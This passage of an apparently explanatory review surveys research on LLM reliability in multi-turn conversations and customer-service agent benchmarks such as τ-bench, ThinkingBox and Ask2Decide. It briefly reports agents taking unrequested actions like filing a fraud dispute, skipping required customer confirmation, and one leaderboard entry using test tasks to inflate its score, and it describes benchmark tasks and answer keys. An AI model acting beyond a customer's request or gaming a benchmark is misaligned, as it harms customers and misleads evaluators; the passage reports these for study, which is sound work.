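| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

SNOWBALL recovered 18% of the performance GPT-4o had lost and 31% of what GPT-4o-mini had lost. RECAP recovered about half, but it is hard to use in practice because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. Telling the models in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before the conversation) that the request might be incomplete and spread over several turns raised scores by only about 1%.

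Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, did not solve the problem either. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 in FULL but was still about 30 in SHARDED, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. A model at this setting can still give different replies to the same input, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change a word. This rarely matters in a single reply, but in a conversation, one different word in the first turn can lead to a different reply from the user and then to a different result.

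### Replacing the model's own replies

The last message in RECAP contains everything that the model gets in CONCAT, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in RECAP. The main difference is the earlier conversation, which includes the model's own wrong answers. In RECAP, the model is also told that those answers were wrong. If the earlier answers cause the drop, removing them should reverse it.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 2,973 finished SHARDED conversations with five models and replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", leaving the user messages unchanged. The same model then generated the last reply again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100. The five models had scored 14 to 22 points lower on SHARDED than on FULL, so removing their earlier replies recovered only a small part of the loss.

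The average combines large gains and large losses. Scores on actions rose by 22 points, while scores on Python functions fell by 13. Four of the five models improved, but DeepSeek V3.2 got 15 points worse. On pass/fail tasks, the replacement turned 51% of the failed conversations into successes and 15% of the successful ones into failures. An early draft of a program is often worth keeping, which may be why the coding results got worse. Repeating "Acknowledged" until it was as long as the original reply had nearly the same effect, so shorter conversations don't explain the gains.

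It is surprising that so much of the loss remained with every reply blanked out, because the model's input then contains all the facts and none of its old mistakes, nearly as in the CONCAT condition. One explanation could be that, as with any fixed script, some of the user's messages no longer fit, such as a "yes" to a question that has been removed. Models may also put too much weight on the last message simply because it is last.

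Li and colleagues next took 237 conversations where the model had done clearly worse in SHARDED than in FULL, and replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement helped in 64% of these conversations. Of the individual replies, 32% were harmful, 11% were useful and 58% made no difference. A reply's effect hardly depended on how close it was to the end of the conversation.

Some of these rescues would have happened anyway, because the conversations had gone badly the first time and a rerun sometimes goes better by chance. Li and colleagues therefore also reran 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, without changing the reply. Replacing the reply improved scores by 8.5 points more than the plain rerun did, compared with an apparent gain of 14.8 points in the full set. It is also hard to be sure which replies matter, because when they repeated 60 of the strongest replacements twice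 more, only 72% had the same kind of effect all three times.

Li and colleagues scored only the last answer, while the original test stops at the first correct one. A model that writes a working function in the third turn and breaks it in the fourth would pass the original test but fail the later one. Scoring the last answer better reflects what a user is left with, although a user who recognizes a good answer may well stop there. The stricter rule should make the losses larger, but GPT-4o lost 19 points in the later test and 28 in the original. Li and colleagues ran each conversation once at a temperature of zero, while the original used ten runs at a temperature of one, so the size of the loss evidently depends on the set-up as well as the model.

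Blanking out old replies would have less effect for coding agents than it has here, because an agent's wrong assumption also remains in the files it has edited.

### Is the model misreading the user?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, think the models can do the tasks but misread what the user wants, so they disagree that the models are fundamentally unreliable. Training rewards a model for being helpful, so it guesses what a typical user would mean and answers that. The simulated user then adds another fact without objecting to the guess, and the model treats the lack of objection as approval.

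They write the argument as a formula. If C is the conversation so far, I a possible intention of the user and R the right response, then:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C), summed over the possible intentions

Liu and colleagues argue that SHARDED lowers only a model's ability to work out the task from the conversation, not its ability to do a task it has understood. They also say that larger models can't fix this, because users leave out information that no model could recover from the conversation alone.

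This last step doesn't fit the experiment very well. By the end of a SHARDED conversation the user has supplied every fact, so a model that still answers "three hours" has already been told that the snowballs melt. Missing information can therefore explain only a bad first answer. Liu and colleagues also cite a near-constant loss of about 60% across models as a sign that size doesn't matter, but in the original results about 60% is the share of the score that models kept.

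Liu and colleagues' remedy is a second model, a mediator, which rewrites the whole conversation as one complete instruction before the first model sees it. The mediator follows guidelines that another model writes by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. Under one guideline, the mediator assumes that a user who hasn't approved the last solution is not satisfied with it. Liu and colleagues report substantial improvements on models including GPT-5.2. Laban and colleagues similarly advise users to gather all the requirements into one message and open a new conversation. Some of the improvement may come from learning the habits of one particular simulated user, and the guideline about approval may not hold for real people, who may say nothing about a solution they are happy with.

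### Newer models

The models in the original experiment are now old. According to Kamath and colleagues, the prize committee discussed this and thought the conclusions still held for the best models of early 2026.

Laban's team has since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and on Python tasks some models lost only 10–20%. The improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the article compares SHARDED with CONCAT, while the original 39% was measured against FULL. Measured against CONCAT, the original loss would have been about 36%.

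Li and colleagues' results also suggest slow progress. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16, while GPT-4o lost 19. Grok had the highest score in FULL, but Luna lost the least, so the best model for a complete request isn't necessarily the best for a conversation.

### When the user changes the request

Shards only ever add to a request. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, which shares two authors with the original paper, also lets the simulated user take things back. It describes what the user wants at each turn as a function (such as finding a restaurant), a set of arguments (such as the city and the cuisine), the arguments the user has mentioned so far, and the correct answer. Three kinds of change are possible:

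- Reveal: the user adds an argument, for instance that the food should be vegan.
- Revise: the user changes an argument, from New York to Brooklyn.
- Switch: the user moves to a related task that keeps some of the arguments, such as booking a table at the restaurant.

The method builds each conversation backwards so that it can keep the original verifiers. The benchmark task becomes the user's final request, and a language model invents earlier values for the user to correct and earlier tasks for the user to abandon. Only the last answer is scored. In the main experiment, the user's messages follow a schedule and use templates with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", so they don't depend on the tested model's replies.

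Each kind of change occurred twice in a conversation, alone or together with the others. These are the scores of GPT 5.5, in per cent:

| Changes to the request | Maths | Database queries | Web-style search | Fixing software issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one message) | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Reveal | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Revise | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Switch | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
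| All three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Revealing the maths problems gradually lowered GPT 5.5's score by only three points and GPT 5.1's by only one. In the original experiment, models lost 27 points on problems from the same maths benchmark. Newer models are probably better at this, but the test is also easier, because the user adds information only twice, in larger pieces, and the templates make clear that the new fact belongs to the old request. Search is the exception, where gradual revealing alone lowered scores by 19 points.

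Switching lowered scores most in maths and database queries. After a switch, the model has to decide which earlier facts still apply, and it did worse when the user then added or corrected something. When GPT 5.1 was asked to state what the user currently wanted in a maths conversation, it was right 98% of the time after two reveals and 82% after two switches. This supports Liu and colleagues' view that models misread the request, at least for this kind of change. But misreading doesn't explain the whole drop, because when every message restated the complete current request, GPT 5.5's score on database queries after switches rose from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it got with a single message.

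The coding results need care because there are only 50 tasks. GPT 5.5's drop from 86% to 80% amounts to three tasks. When all three changes occurred, three of the nine models (GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3) fell to 0%, while the other six lost between 0 and 18 points. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* attributes the collapses to 0% to agents like GPT 5.1 using up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching the code. Two other models that often hit the limit got 200 calls instead, and neither collapsed. The zeros are therefore better evidence about the limit than about how well these models follow a changing request.

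### Does anybody reveal a task like this?

One objection to all these experiments is that people don't give one fact per message. Someone asking about snowballs would mention the melting in the same message as the number per hour. Laban and colleagues concede that their shards are unrealistic and possibly adversarial, and describe the experiment as a stress test.

There is some evidence that people leave information out of their requests. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were shown a complete question to put to a chatbot and passed on all of it only 34% of the time. This shows that incomplete requests are normal, but not that people then supply the rest one fact at a time. For coding, records of real sessions are better evidence.

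Laban and colleagues reply that real conversations are probably harder than theirs, because their simulated user never wanders off the subject, never gives up in frustration and provides all the necessary information by the end. Laban also told The Decoder that users who change their minds would probably cause larger losses, and the results on switching tasks support this for maths and database queries.

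The reply leaves out the ways real users help. Someone who reads "three hours" after the fourth message can see that the model hasn't accounted for the melting, and will probably say so. The simulated user rarely corrected a wrong guess, because nothing in its instructions encouraged it to. Real users can also answer several questions at once, which this one could not. The loss with real users could be larger or smaller than 39%, depending on how often they notice a wrong assumption, and that can't be measured with a simulated user that seldom objects.

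## Tests with a simulated customer, tools and a database

In the sharded conversations, the simulated user supplied a new fact in almost every turn, whether or not the model had asked. Questions matter more in customer-service benchmarks, where the simulated customer holds back details until the agent asks, and the agent needs those details to update a company's records correctly. The best-known family of such tests began in June 2024 with τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues built at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents.

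### One retail task, step by step

τ-bench covers an online shop and an airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 kinds of product and 1,000 orders. The agent has six tools for reading the database and seven for changing it, along with a written company policy. A user simulator plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent never sees.

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), who extended the benchmark in *τ²-Bench*, print the instructions for one retail customer, Ivan Hernandez. He wants to know when his order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If he can't cancel just the purifier, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund goes to a gift card. Otherwise he will keep everything. The conversation should go roughly like this:

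1. Hernandez asks when the order will arrive. The policy requires the agent to identify him first, by email address or by name and postcode. He has forgotten his email address, so the agent has to ask for the other two.
2. The agent looks up the order. Suppose it is still pending. The agent tells him it hasn't shipped.
3. He asks to cancel the air purifier. The agent may change a pending order's address, payment method or product options, but nothing else, so it has to refuse.
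4. He asks to cancel the whole order and put the refund on a gift card. Under the policy, refunds go to the original payment method. If he paid by credit card, the agent has to refuse again, and he keeps the order.

To score the run, the tester carries out the correct actions on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left. In this version of events there are no actions to carry out, so the agent passes if it has changed nothing. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer a particular fact. Otherwise, the agent can look things up in any order and word its replies in any way.

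### What a matching database can hide

An agent that never replied to Hernandez would also leave his order unchanged. To catch such agents, *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) pairs each of 96 impossible retail tasks with a similar task that can be done. In the impossible version, the agent should name the obstacle and change nothing, but an agent that always does nothing will fail the possible version. The customer can't remove the obstacle by answering a question, so these pairs test whether an agent knows when to stop but provide little evidence of whether it can ask the right questions.

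Lucky guesses are harder to catch. To cancel an order, a customer has to confirm one of two reasons, "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake", which is then saved in the order's record. An agent that picks a reason without asking will sometimes be right, and the database will then be the same as if it had asked. The policy also requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change, but an agent that skips this step leaves the same records as one that waits for the answer.

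*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared the actions in τ-bench runs with those in a successful reference run. The odds of success fell by 55–96% for each extra or missing state-changing action, depending on the model and domain. Differences in the number of lookups had much less effect, largely because of the scoring, since a lookup can't alter the database. Careless information-gathering could still harm customers.

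A good score shows that an agent can collect facts it couldn't guess, such as a postcode, and apply rules even when the customer wants an exception. Hernandez, for example, asks twice for something the policy forbids.

### One success and eight in a row

The first results, from 2024, are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks in a single run. When Yao and colleagues repeated the retail tasks, its chance of completing the same task in all eight of eight runs was only about 25%.

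Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k because a company receives the same request from thousands of customers, who each word it differently and get one attempt. The simulated customer's wording also varies from run to run, so repeating a task is a rough test of whether the agent copes with such variation.

If GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance of success on every retail task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time, rather than 25%. It must have almost always succeeded on some tasks and had varying results on others.

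### When the customer has to do part of the work

In τ-bench, only the agent can change anything. Barres and colleagues added a telecom company whose customers have to fix their own phones while the agent tells them how. The simulated customer has 30 tools for a mock phone, such as one that turns off airplane mode, and the agent can't use any of them.

In one task, the phone of the simulated customer, John Smith, shows "No Service" because the test starts with airplane mode on and the SIM card loose. When the agent asks what the phone shows, Smith calls a function that reads the phone's status and reports that airplane mode is on. He turns it off as instructed, but there is still no signal. The agent then asks him to check the SIM card, which the phone doesn't recognize, and to take it out and put it back, which restores the signal. The verifier checks only that the phone has service at the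 end.

A program assembles these tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with a function that causes it, the actions that fix it and a check that it is gone. The program combines faults from up to 15 groups and confirms that the problem disappears only after all the fixes are made. It produced 2,285 tasks, and Barres and colleagues chose 114 of them.

GPT-4.1 completed 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks, but only 34% of the telecom tasks. To separate failures of reasoning from failures of guiding the customer, Barres and colleagues ran the telecom tasks in three ways:

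- Default: the agent diagnoses the problem and guides the customer through the fix.
- No-User: the agent gets a written summary of the problem and operates the phone itself.
- Oracle Plan: the agent gets the correct list of actions in advance, but still has to guide the customer.

GPT-4.1 scored 18 points lower in Default than in No-User, and o4-mini scored 25 points lower. Barres and colleagues attribute these drops to the difficulty of working through another person. But GPT-4.1 still failed almost half the tasks in No-User, where it controlled the phone directly, so reasoning was at least as large a problem. Giving the models the correct plan also raised both scores over Default, with a larger gain for o4-mini.

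The No-User summary may also have made the tasks easier by stating what would count as success. Removing the customer removes the simulator's mistakes too. Two people reviewed each conversation in a sample and found that a simulator mistake made the task impossible in 6% of the telecom conversations, which is too few to explain an 18-point drop. Having control of the phone helped less on long tasks, where the gap between the two modes narrowed from 30–40 points to less than 20. Agents in Default completed almost none of the tasks that needed more than seven actions.

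The simulator did worse in the older domains than in telecom. It made a mistake in 40% of retail conversations and 47% of airline ones, and in 12–13% of conversations the mistake made the task impossible. If mistakes of that second kind occurred at random, they would limit a flawless agent's pass^8 to about 36% on retail tasks. Barres and colleagues think the telecom simulator is more reliable because the mock phone limits what the simulated customer can do and say, so the customer can't easily report a signal that the phone doesn't show.

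Barres and colleagues also gave some customers a personality. Agents did better with a patient 41-year-old office administrator than with an easily flustered 64-year-old retired librarian. Oddly, customers with no described personality were at least as difficult as the librarian.

### Wrong answer keys

Agents can also fail because the answer key is wrong. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon audited τ-bench and found that errors in the data limited scores to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. The customer's instructions also lacked necessary detail in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. For example, a customer may want to pay with "the credit card" but have several on file. If the agent sensibly asks which one to use, the simulator has to make up an answer, and the agent passes only if that answer happens to match the key.

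Hernandez's order shows that a task can easily have two defensible endings. The policy also lets a customer switch the payment method on a pending order to a gift card with enough money on it, so an agent could suggest switching first and then cancelling. It is unclear whether the gift card would then be the "original" payment method, but the answer key can accept only one reading.

Barres and colleagues had reviewed the older tasks for their 2025 release by running them and looking for problems such as missing detail. Cuadron and colleagues said the errors were still there and published a corrected set, τ-Bench Verified. A group at Princeton instead removed the faulty airline tasks, leaving 26 of the 50. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the reasons, which include tasks set on past dates and answer keys that include cancelling flights the policy does not allow the agent to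 cancel. The best agent scored 83.1% on the remaining tasks, above the 70% that had been the limit for all 50.

The Princeton group also found that one agent on its leaderboard had used a file of worked examples containing tasks from the test, and it deleted that agent's results in December 2025 (Princeton HAL, *TAU-bench Airline*).

In March 2026, Sierra released a version, described in *τ³-Bench*, that includes many of Amazon's corrections and several from Anthropic. The project's code page, *tau2 bench*, reports more than 75 fixes. *J-tau*, a Japanese edition that other researchers released in October 2026, makes its own repairs to 6 of the 50 airline tasks and 12 of the 114 retail tasks. It leaves all 114 telecom tasks unchanged, probably because the program that generated them also checked that each could be solved.

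These errors matter more now that models score so high. In August 2026, AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026), a page that collects published scores, listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 91.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 91.7%. Both are just below the 92% that Cuadron and colleagues thought possible with the faulty answer keys. If these runs used the uncorrected tasks, the two models may have had almost no room to improve their scores, and a new model could overtake them only by matching the mistakes in the answer keys. Stanford AIMS's database entry *tau2-bench* lists that benchmark as saturated.

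### Banking and voice

Sierra's 2026 version adds a bank whose rules no longer fit in one policy document, so the agent has to search 698 documents about accounts, cards and internal procedures while it talks to the customer. According to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, a task requires on average 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. Some tools appear only in the documents, so the agent has to find the right page before it can, for example, issue a temporary credit.

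At the launch in March 2026, GPT-5.2 did best, completing 25.5% of the tasks in one run and 9.3% in all four runs. Even when Sierra gave agents the relevant documents, the best score was about 40%, so finding them was not the only difficulty. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% in one run and 20.6% in all four. It searched about half as often as GPT-5.2 but used more precise queries, and it searched again when the customer brought up something new.

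Some agents did everything the customer wanted but failed because they also took actions the customer hadn't requested. For example, an agent correctly orders a replacement card but also files a fraud dispute. The database comparison detects this mistake, which the agent could have avoided by asking first.

Some of the bank's tasks also had wrong answer keys. *SENTINEL* (2026) compared 2,572 failed runs with the correct actions and found tasks that no correct agent could pass. The keys to these tasks either contradicted the policy and the customer's instructions or depended on something they left open. So part of the gap between 37.4% and 100% may be impossible to close without further repairs to the tasks.

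In the voice version, agents deal with accents, background noise and interruptions. The best text agents complete about 85% of these 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks, but Sierra found that voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed only 26–38% under realistic conditions. Many calls failed at the start, when the customer spelled out a name or email address and the agent misheard a letter. In other calls, the agent couldn't hear the customer's "yes" over the noise and repeatedly asked for confirmation. *τ-Voice* attributes 79–90% of the failures to the agents, which leaves the rest to the simulated caller and other parts of the set-up.

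### ThinkingBox and its twenty attempts

Microsoft's ThinkingBox applies the same approach to more kinds of company and repeats each task far more often. It has 507 tasks, about a hundred each for an online shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, the IT desk of an online bank, and IT and HR support at a consulting firm. Li, Ko and colleagues (*One Success Isn't Reliability*, 2026) modelled the tasks on confidential cases from real companies but invented all the people and records.

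Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes one such test, in which a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The simulated guest doesn't give the booking reference or explain that "quiet" means away from elevators and ice machines unless the agent asks. To pass, the agent has to add the request to the booking and mark the support ticket as solved.

The verifier compares all the records with the expected ones, so it also catches a duplicate ticket or a change to another guest's booking. In this task, an LLM judge also answers one yes/no question, whether the agent told the guest that the room isn't guaranteed. If c₁ to cₘ are the results of the checks, each 1 or 0, the score for a run is their product:

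V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

One failed check therefore fails the run. Each model attempted every task 20 times. The table gives each model's average success rate and the share of tasks it completed in all 20 attempts.

| Model | Average run | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 13.8% |
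| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 3.2% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average, but Opus 5 succeeded on every attempt at 241 tasks, compared with only 128 for GPT-5.4. A company could therefore expect Opus 5 to handle nearly twice as many kinds of request reliably. Kimi-K2.6 and Opus 4.6, at the bottom of the table, also have almost the same average. Kimi-K2.6 completed 84% of the tasks at least once, compared with 70% for Opus 4.6, but seldom repeated its successes.

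Some of the other scores are puzzling. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than GPT-5.4, averaged 58.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 37.9% in Microsoft's first leaderboard but 32.1% in the later one by Li and colleagues. In the later leaderboard, it completed only 8% of the car insurance tasks, while the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 completed 54%. Opus and Sonnet score nearly the same on τ-bench's retail tasks, so a problem with the set-up seems a more likely cause of Opus's low insurance score than a weakness in car insurance.

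On 477 of the 507 tasks, the verifier doesn't check what the agent tells the customer. An agent that adds the right request to a booking and then says it couldn't do so will pass. The simulated customers, all played by GPT-5.4-mini, are also easier to deal with than many real ones because they cooperate, keep the same goal and never misremember a detail. Li and colleagues used two LLM judges to look for invented facts in 19,390 of the simulator's replies. People who reviewed 120 of these replies usually agreed when the judges called a reply sound, but much less often when the judges flagged one, so it remains unclear how often the simulator makes things up.

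Li and colleagues also sorted the failed runs by what went wrong. In about 80% of them, the agent didn't recover from a tool error, a lookup that found nothing or an action the system refused. In 10% it made the wrong change, in 7% it left the customer's request unresolved or gave a contradictory answer, and in 3% it never attempted the change. There was no separate category for failing to ask a clarifying question. If an agent guessed a booking reference and found nothing, that would probably count as a tool failure, and if it guessed which of two rooms the guest meant, that would probably count as a wrong change, although a question would have prevented both.

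## When a question is worth asking, and tests on short tasks

A clarifying question can stop an agent from changing the wrong booking, but it also takes the customer's time. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, gives a rule for when a question is worth that time. Researchers have mostly used short tasks, such as puzzles, timetables and small programs, to test whether models ask good questions, because these tasks let them control which facts are missing.

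### What a question is worth

The developer who asked for retries didn't say how many attempts the download function should make. The agent can guess or ask. Let p be the chance that its guess is right, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of asking. A right guess costs nothing, so the expected cost of guessing is:

p × 0 + (1 − p) × L = (1 − p)L

If the developer's answer would settle the matter, asking costs c and nothing more. The agent should therefore ask if:

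(1 − p)L > c

Suppose the agent's best guess is three attempts, with p = 0.6. The developer would need 30 minutes to notice and fix a wrong number, and 3 minutes to read and answer a question. Guessing then takes 0.4 × 30 = 12 minutes of the developer's time on average, four times as long as asking. The two options take equal time when 1 − p = 3/30, so the agent should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. If a wrong guess took only 5 minutes to notice and fix, the threshold would fall to 40%, and the agent should write "3" without asking.

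A fixed confidence threshold therefore can't suit every task. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general formula, which they trace to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966. It also covers answers that only narrow the possibilities. Let b stand for the agent's beliefs about what the user wants, V(b) for the expected value of the best action under those beliefs, and b_y for the beliefs after the answer y. Then:

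value of a question = Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b), summed over the possible answers

In the retry example, V(b) is −12 minutes and V(b_y) is 0 for every answer, so the question is worth 12 minutes, as before. Dong and colleagues had language models estimate these quantities and keep asking questions as long as the value of the best one exceeded the penalty for asking it. They tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, and in 18 of 20 conditions it did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative.

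The formula values an answer only by what the agent would do differently. Learning whether a developer uses Windows or Linux may remove a lot of uncertainty, but it is worth nothing if the function works the same way on both. An answer can also give permission, as when a customer confirms a cancellation. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) therefore lists authorization, along with beliefs and the value of later actions, among the things an answer must change to be worth anything.

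### Where the simple rule goes wrong

The rule treats each gap separately, but gaps are often linked. Suppose the developer has also left it unclear which of two functions to change. The agent is 60% sure of each guess, each question takes 3 minutes, and the agent loses 10 minutes in total if either or both guesses are wrong. If it guesses both, it is right with probability 0.36, so it loses 6.4 minutes on average. Asking one question and guessing the other answer takes an average of 3 + 4 = 7 minutes, and asking both takes 6. Asking both is therefore the best plan, even though neither question is worth asking alone. An agent using the method of Dong and colleagues would ask neither, because the method looks only one question ahead.

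Some answers don't help, because the user doesn't know the answer or misunderstands the question. If only a fraction r of answers resolve the uncertainty, the agent still has to guess in the other cases, and the condition for asking becomes r(1 − p)L > c. With r = 0.5, the threshold in the first example drops from 90% to 80%.

Users can also correct an agent that never asked. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that compares asking with acting now and being corrected later. If a correction takes the same 3 minutes as an answer, and nothing else is lost, then L = c and the agent should go ahead unless its guess is certain to be wrong. The assumption that nothing else is lost fits a one-line edit better than a deleted database. In a household planning test, the assistant satisfied 56–59%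 of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

The most serious practical problem is estimating p, because agents judge their own chances of success poorly. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared coding agents' predictions with their results. The agents succeeded on 22–35% of tasks but systematically predicted higher rates. In one example, an agent predicted a 72% chance of success before anybody had written any code. If the agent in the retry example estimated p at 95% when it was actually 60%, it would expect guessing to waste 1.5 minutes, and wouldn't ask.

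Adjusting the confidence estimates afterwards helps only a little. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found stated confidence useful for ranking cases but too high to use as a probability without correction. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) made such a correction, but the resulting probabilities predicted success only slightly better than using the benchmark's average pass rate for every task. Such probabilities would show that an agent often fails, but not which request it should ask about. These figures are for whole tasks, though, and an agent might judge a single gap in a request more accurately.

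### One missing fact

In QuestBench, the 2025 benchmark from Google DeepMind that separates ambiguity from missing information, every incomplete problem lacks exactly one fact. This makes it possible to work out the right question in advance. Li and colleagues used three kinds of problem:

- Logic: given rules such as "if Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn" and a few facts about her, the model has to find the one further fact that would decide whether she has some other property.
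- Planning: the model has to find the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks, but doesn't know, for instance, whether block d is on block b.
- School maths: the problem, in words or equations, lacks one number.

The model doesn't get an answer to its question. It only has to pick the right one, usually from a list.

The best models nearly always found the missing number in the maths problems, but none found the right question in more than half of the logic or planning problems. Many of these models could solve the same problems when nothing was missing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning step by step, solved 79% of the complete logic problems and 70% of the complete planning problems, but chose the right question for only 37% and 34% of the incomplete ones. Li and colleagues tested these old models between June 2024 and March 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models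 would do.

The logic comparison is also weaker than it looks. A complete logic problem has a yes/no answer, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Li and colleagues tried to control for differences in solving ability by keeping only the incomplete problems for which the model had solved at least one completed version. In logic this removed 18 of Claude's 1,150 problems, probably because one lucky guess was enough to keep a problem. In planning it removed about a third, and Claude still chose the wrong question in 57% of the rest. The planning result is better evidence that a model can solve a problem without being able to find what is missing from it.

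Finding the question could be harder than solving a planning problem, which takes only one plan, because the model has to consider several possible starting positions and work out which fact would separate those that need different plans. A conventional search program found the right question in 94% of the planning problems when it searched ten steps deep.

Li and colleagues also mixed complete and incomplete problems and let the models reply "not sure". In planning, 42% of the problems lacked a fact, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking replied "not sure" in fewer than 5% of cases when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. An agent has to detect that information is missing before it can choose a question to ask.

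### Facts that change the plan

QuestBench treats a question as right or wrong, whereas *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each missing fact matters. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent gets a short request and a set of records. A simulated operator knows several facts missing from the records, and the agent can question the operator before submitting a plan.

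In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles while keeping the total distance short. The records give vehicle 1's return deadline as 11:40, but today it is 10:00. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. The vehicle 2 deadline sounds just as important, but it doesn't change the best plan. Tang and colleagues call such a fact a twin. An agent that understands its own plan should ask about vehicle 1 first, while an agent that asks about everything will learn both facts equally often.

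A solver, a program that finds the best plan for a fully stated problem, determines which facts matter. A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to 1. For each missing fact, Tang and colleagues calculate the regret:

regret = minimum over all plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

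Regret is the loss that even the safest plan risks if the agent doesn't find out which case is true. When one plan is best in both cases, the regret is 0 and there is no reason to ask. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but leaves the best blend unchanged, so its regret is 0 once the other facts are known. The price of maltose changes the best blend, and its regret is 0.093. Unlike the simple rule, regret doesn't require an estimate of p, but this means it gives an unlikely possibility as much weight as a likely one.

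The rides also show how gaps can be linked. The return time of vehicle 1 has a regret of 0.353 if the agent knows only the records, but this falls to 0.007 once the agent knows everything else. For an unwritten rule that no ride may last longer than 25 minutes, regret instead rises from 0 to 0.141. Tang and colleagues count a fact as decisive if it matters in either situation.

Four models attempted each task once with facts missing and once with every fact supplied. The table shows their first plans, before the operator had accepted or rejected anything.

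| Model | Questions per task | Infeasible plans, facts missing | Loss, facts missing | Loss, all facts given | Decisive facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

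When the models had all the facts, 5–28% of their first plans were infeasible, compared with 58–98% when they had to ask. The three models that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the decisive facts and 32–41% of the twins, so they were only slightly better at finding what mattered than at collecting details. This advantage disappeared on 17 of the larger tasks. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions each and learned 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the twins.

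The operator's rules account for some of this. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so "is anything different today?" goes unanswered, although a real dispatcher would probably answer it. It also sends at most 15 messages, so an agent with dozens of flights or clients can't ask about them all. Tang and colleagues need the first rule because one general question could otherwise reveal every fact, but real users might well give an agent more information than this test does. It is also hard to guess that vehicle 1 has a new deadline when the records list an old one. An agent could still use its solver to find out which deadlines would change the plan if they moved, and ask about those first, which Tang and colleagues suggest as a next step.

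The operator can reject a plan, and the agent may then revise it up to twice. Revision improved every model's plans. GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost no questions, cut its loss from 0.98 to 0.62, and the other three models ended within 0.03 of each other. Scoring only the final plan would therefore have hidden most of the difference in how the models asked questions.

The revisions were harder than they might have been because the simulated operator imitates 19 people who played the role in 79 sessions. When these people saw a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, so an agent that waits for a correction may learn only that something is wrong.

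### Short programs with something taken out

Two benchmarks from 2026 apply the same idea to code. *ClarEval* starts from 750 short programming problems and makes three defective versions of each. One version omits the goal, another omits technical conditions, and the third replaces a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up". GPT-4o wrote these versions, and three software engineers checked them. About 12% were discarded or rewritten.

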